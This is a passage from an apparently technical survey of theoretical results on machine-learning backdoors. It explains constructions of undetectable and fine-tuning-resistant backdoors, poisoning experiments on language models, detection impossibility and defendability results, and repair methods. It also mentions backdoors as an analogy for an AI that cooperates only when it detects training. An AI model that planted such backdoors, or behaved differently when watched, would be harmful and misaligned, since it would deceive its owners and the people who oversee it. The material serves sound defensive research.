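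All of Khilar's main tests used one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models, since the TrojAI programme found that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex networks.

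## Mathematical results on what can be detected or repaired

When a detector fails in an experiment, a better one might still succeed. A proof can rule that out, but only for the models and attackers covered by its assumptions. Theorists have proved that a dishonest trainer can build certain models whose backdoor no efficient inspector can find. They have also proved that, for some simple tasks, an owner can correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Neither result applies to an ordinary poisoned image classifier.

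In this section, a program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and most of the negative results below assume that no efficient program can solve them.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, defines a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a model and returns it with a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input x slightly, into an x′ that the model classifies differently.

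Let h be a model from an honest training program and h̃ a model from the dishonest one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = "poisoned"] − Pr[A(h̃) = "poisoned"]| ≤ negl(n),

where n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. Any efficient detector then has an AUC of practically 0.5. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only send inputs and read outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that receive all the weights.

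The definition describes what happens as n grows, but not how large n must be before a particular model is safe from a particular inspector.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to prove that the updates come from them. The signer can compute a signature for any message with a private key, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages.

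The attacker treats each input as three parts: the content w, a single bit y and a space for a signature σ. For a classifier with the two labels +1 and −1, the backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The attacker uses the bit y to choose the classifier's output and signs the content. In an image, the signature could in principle be hidden in brightness differences too small to see.

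Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training program if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester querying the models could tell them apart only by forging a signature.

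Even an inspector who has the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so trigger reconstruction would fail on this model. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so someone reading the weights might recognise and remove it without being able to trigger the backdoor.

### Seeing triggered inputs does not help

Anyone who sees one photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square can identify the trigger. If the trigger is a digital signature, copying it onto another picture does nothing, because a signature is valid only for the content it was computed from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this kind of backdoor non-replicable.

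To prove it, they imagine an observer who asks the attacker for many triggered inputs and then produces a new pair of similar inputs with different labels. If either new input contains a valid signature, the observer has forged it, which the assumption rules out. If neither does, the pair results from some other weakness in the model, and the observer could have found it without the attacker's help by generating their own pair of keys, putting their own verification key into a copy of the model and making the example inputs themselves.

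The guarantee is therefore only that triggered inputs don't make an outsider better at fooling the model. The outsider may still succeed with an adversarial example or with a natural trigger like those Tao and colleagues found in clean models.

### Why fine-tuning may leave the model unchanged

The signature check also tends to survive fine-tuning. Its output on clean inputs is always "invalid", so in many networks fine-tuning on those inputs does not correct its weights, just as it does not correct the trigger-specific units that Fine-Pruning was designed to remove.

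Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker can turn any network into another that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change. The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, whatever loss the owner uses.

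The construction makes the network about three times as large and one layer deeper. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so an owner who noticed the three identical copies in the network could still delete two and fine-tune the third.

### A backdoor that the weights don't reveal

The second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have all the weights, but it works only for a restricted kind of network. The network has one hidden layer and computes

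h(x) = sign of Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

The training program draws the lists of numbers g_i and the offsets b_i at random and learns only the output weights w_i. An honest program draws the numbers in each g_i from a normal distribution.

The attacker first picks a secret key k, a list of numbers as long as the input, and then draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i·k is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-periods. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign. A sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7, which flips the label.

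An earlier result in cryptography shows that no efficient program can tell the attacker's g_i from normally generated ones if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker trains the rest of the model normally, so any efficient program that could tell a backdoored model from a clean one could also tell the g_i apart. Under the lattice assumption, therefore, no efficient detector can work on these networks, including spectral signatures.

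The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers. A client who verified the training data and every step of the computation, but let the trainer supply the randomness, would miss the backdoor. The paper gives a similar construction, under a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive the training of a modern image classifier, which adjusts all of its many layers. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because subtracting x from x′ gives the key. The team did not find a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They suggested obfuscation, which is rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand, as a natural approach, but warned that its standard guarantees are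 not strong enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis and colleagues, studies the case of obfuscated networks.

These results also limit what a buyer can learn from a robustness test. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

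A client can avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers for training and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed program. This works only if the client knows which program to ask for, so it gives little protection to someone who is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a backdoor this well

The signature theorem contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that no backdoor is secret, but it doesn't contradict their experiments. Their networks learned to respond to a patch by training on poisoned images, while the theorem concerns a model that someone deliberately built around a cryptographic check.

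Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning with false labels can't produce this kind of secrecy. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that V influences the training only through the labels. Let S be a set of m examples labelled according to V, and let B check whether the finished model gives the attacker's answer. Then

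h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that learns V from m examples. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and goes off on a share ε₀ of the others, h_S is wrong on at most the larger of these two shares.

A defender with m labelled examples can therefore recover the attacker's rule by rerunning the attacker's training. For the same reason, an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that nobody can efficiently learn from examples, such as a signature check.

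Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The trigger was present if the remainder was at least 512.

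With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both sets of models had close to 50% accuracy, about what guessing would achieve. The poisoned models still correctly classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

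This only partly supports Sun's position. The theorem assumes a defender who already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which Sun's outsider lacks. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, which an attacker can make hard. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness or design the training inputs around a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method of this kind. For example, a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer.

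### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. The inspector must decide between two hypotheses, "clean" and "backdoored", and can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a backdoor.

"On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem" proves that no detector can work universally, without any knowledge of the attacker, unless the set of values the data can take is very small. This exception presumably doesn't cover image classification, since even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784, or about 10^236, possible values.

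A useful detector must therefore rely on assumptions about the attacker. MNTD makes them explicit by simulating attacks, while Neural Cleanse relies implicitly on triggers being small. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly concluded that planted features can't be distinguished from natural ones without further assumptions.

Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and they prove a positive result. The impossibility theorem rules out a detector that works against all attackers, but not a good detector for patch triggers.

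### Judging one input instead of the whole model

If a model may contain a backdoor that nobody can find, its owner can still ask the narrower question of whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this question as a game between an attacker and a defender who has the full description of the model.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions with two possible outputs.
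2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an original function with a strange exception at x*, then plant the backdoor by moving that exception somewhere else. The normal and tampered functions would look alike, so the defender could only guess which was which.

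For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence works reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

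The defender tests a suspicious input by relearning the function from random examples. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function. With so few inputs, there is at least an 80% chance that the sample includes none of the rare inputs where f and f* disagree, so the labels usually match f. The defender fits a new function to these examples and uses it to predict the suspicious input's label, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the suspect function's label, the input is probably the trigger.

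The proof that no strategy can do much better uses a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker changes the label of one input, and the other labels give no evidence of the change.

The proof gives the defender a winning probability of at least about 1 − 15 · VC · ε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this bound is 98.5%. Image networks are much more flexible. If the VC dimension of a ResNet-18 is roughly its number of weights, 11 million, a 90% guarantee requires the backdoor to affect fewer than about six inputs in ten billion. The defender would then need more than 300 million pictures for each vote. The guarantee is for the worst case, so a defence may do better on real networks, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

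### When a fast defence exists

The strategy above also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask when an efficient defence exists. They compare efficient defence with efficient learnability. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient program can learn any function in it to any desired accuracy from random labelled examples.

Any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the same vote with the efficient learning program. Some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently, at least in a model of computation where all programs can consult a shared random function. In that setting, the researchers construct a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that agrees with the original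 nearly everywhere. The example is rather artificial, and the researchers are still looking for a natural one.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a particular leaf k checks deep with probability 2^−k.

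Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most 2^−60 of inputs. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. For that set to be small enough, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60, so at least one is 30 or more. In the original tree, a random input gets that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore flag any input that ends at a depth of 30 or more, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

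The opposite extreme is the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size. These networks of simple logical operations can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed size. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for this class, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist.

In the proof, the original circuit computes a function whose one-bit outputs look random to anyone without the key. The backdoored circuit gives the opposite output on x* alone. It contains a punctured key, which can compute every output except the one at x*, and the obfuscation hides the puncturing. The defender sees one bit at x* and cannot efficiently tell whether it is the original output or its opposite.

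Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the same barrier rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network. This result doesn't show that trained networks are this hard to defend. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though trained networks may be hard to understand in a less formal sense. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the trigger in that case need not be random.

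### Averaging away a small trigger

An owner who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a method that replaces the model's output on x with its average output on many noisy copies of x. Let h be a model with outputs between −1 and 1, and h̃ its average under random noise of size σ. They prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

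which means that a small change to the input can't change the averaged output by much. This holds for any h, however maliciously somebody designed it. The cost is accuracy. If the correct answer changes gradually with the input, at a rate of at most L, and the inputs are spread evenly over a region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values.

The bound is of little use against patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels can be a change of size √27, or about 5.2, if colours run from 0 to 1. To guarantee that such a patch moves the output by less than 0.5, σ has to be about 40 times the difference between black and white, and that much noise leaves nothing of the picture. Even the sharpest possible bound for this kind of averaging would require a σ of about 8. The method suits faint triggers better, but an attacker who knows σ can use a stronger trigger.

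### Repair without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They compare removing a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor to washing germs off one's hands. Their method doesn't need the model's weights, and the owner can check everything it assumes about the suspect model. But it also assumes that the correct answers follow a known kind of rule.

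As a small example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the correct answer f(x) is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. The model is right on every input except five that the attacker has corrupted. One of these is 20, for which the model returns 7 instead of 60.

To find f(20) without querying the model on 20 itself, the owner picks a random number r, queries the model on 20 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This works because f(20 + r) − f(r) = f(20) for any linear function of this kind. With r = 45, the model returns 94 for 65 and 34 for 45, so f(20) = 94 − 34 = 60.

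One of the two queries may hit a corrupted input. Each query by itself is uniformly random, so this happens for at most 10 of the 101 possible values of r. If the owner repeats the calculation with 15 independent values of r and takes the most common answer, the result is wrong less than once in 30,000 times. This holds even if the attacker chooses which input to attack, because the attacker can't predict which inputs the owner will query.

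An attacker could defeat this defence only by corrupting the model's outputs on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Adding noise to the suspicious input doesn't give the same protection, because the attacker can corrupt the outputs on all inputs near it with hardly any effect on average accuracy.

Unlike in this example, real inputs may be lists of real numbers, random shifts can produce inputs that never occur in practice, and the correct answers may be only approximately linear. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore draw random points that are related to the suspicious input but individually look like ordinary data. They prove that, for tasks with nearly linear answers, an efficient procedure can compute an answer for any chosen input, and with high probability that answer is nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

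They extend this to answers that are close to a polynomial. For another class of yes-or-no functions, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits, they can produce an entire clean model. They also show that no repair of this kind can be secure for every data distribution, so a secure repair must assume something about the task.

In Christiano's game, the trigger must be random because the defender effectively has to recover the original function's exact answer on it. Here, the attacker may choose the input, but the repaired answer only has to be accurate on average and independent of any backdoor. It can still be wrong on a particular input, as an honestly trained model's answer can. The repair is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, and a rule as simple as f(x) = 3x is easy to learn from scratch.

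### The distance to image classification

The linear method works because a known formula connects the correct answer on one input with the correct answers on random others. Nobody has such a formula for photographs. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign produces a blur that may have no correct label, and subtracting one label from another can't recover "stop sign". STRIP also blends pictures, but it has no comparable proof. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

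The signature backdoor is closer to practice, since it can be added to any classifier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that it could be a viable attack, and describe signature checks that fit into a network of only four layers. But they offer proofs and no experiments, and a picture would have to carry the signature intact. If the signature were stored in faint brightness differences, compressing or resizing the file, or photographing a printed copy, would probably destroy it. Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a damaged message can still be read, could make the trigger less fragile. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera with a sticker would still find ordinary poisoning easier, although that kind of attack can't have cryptographic secrecy, according to Kaneko's theorem.
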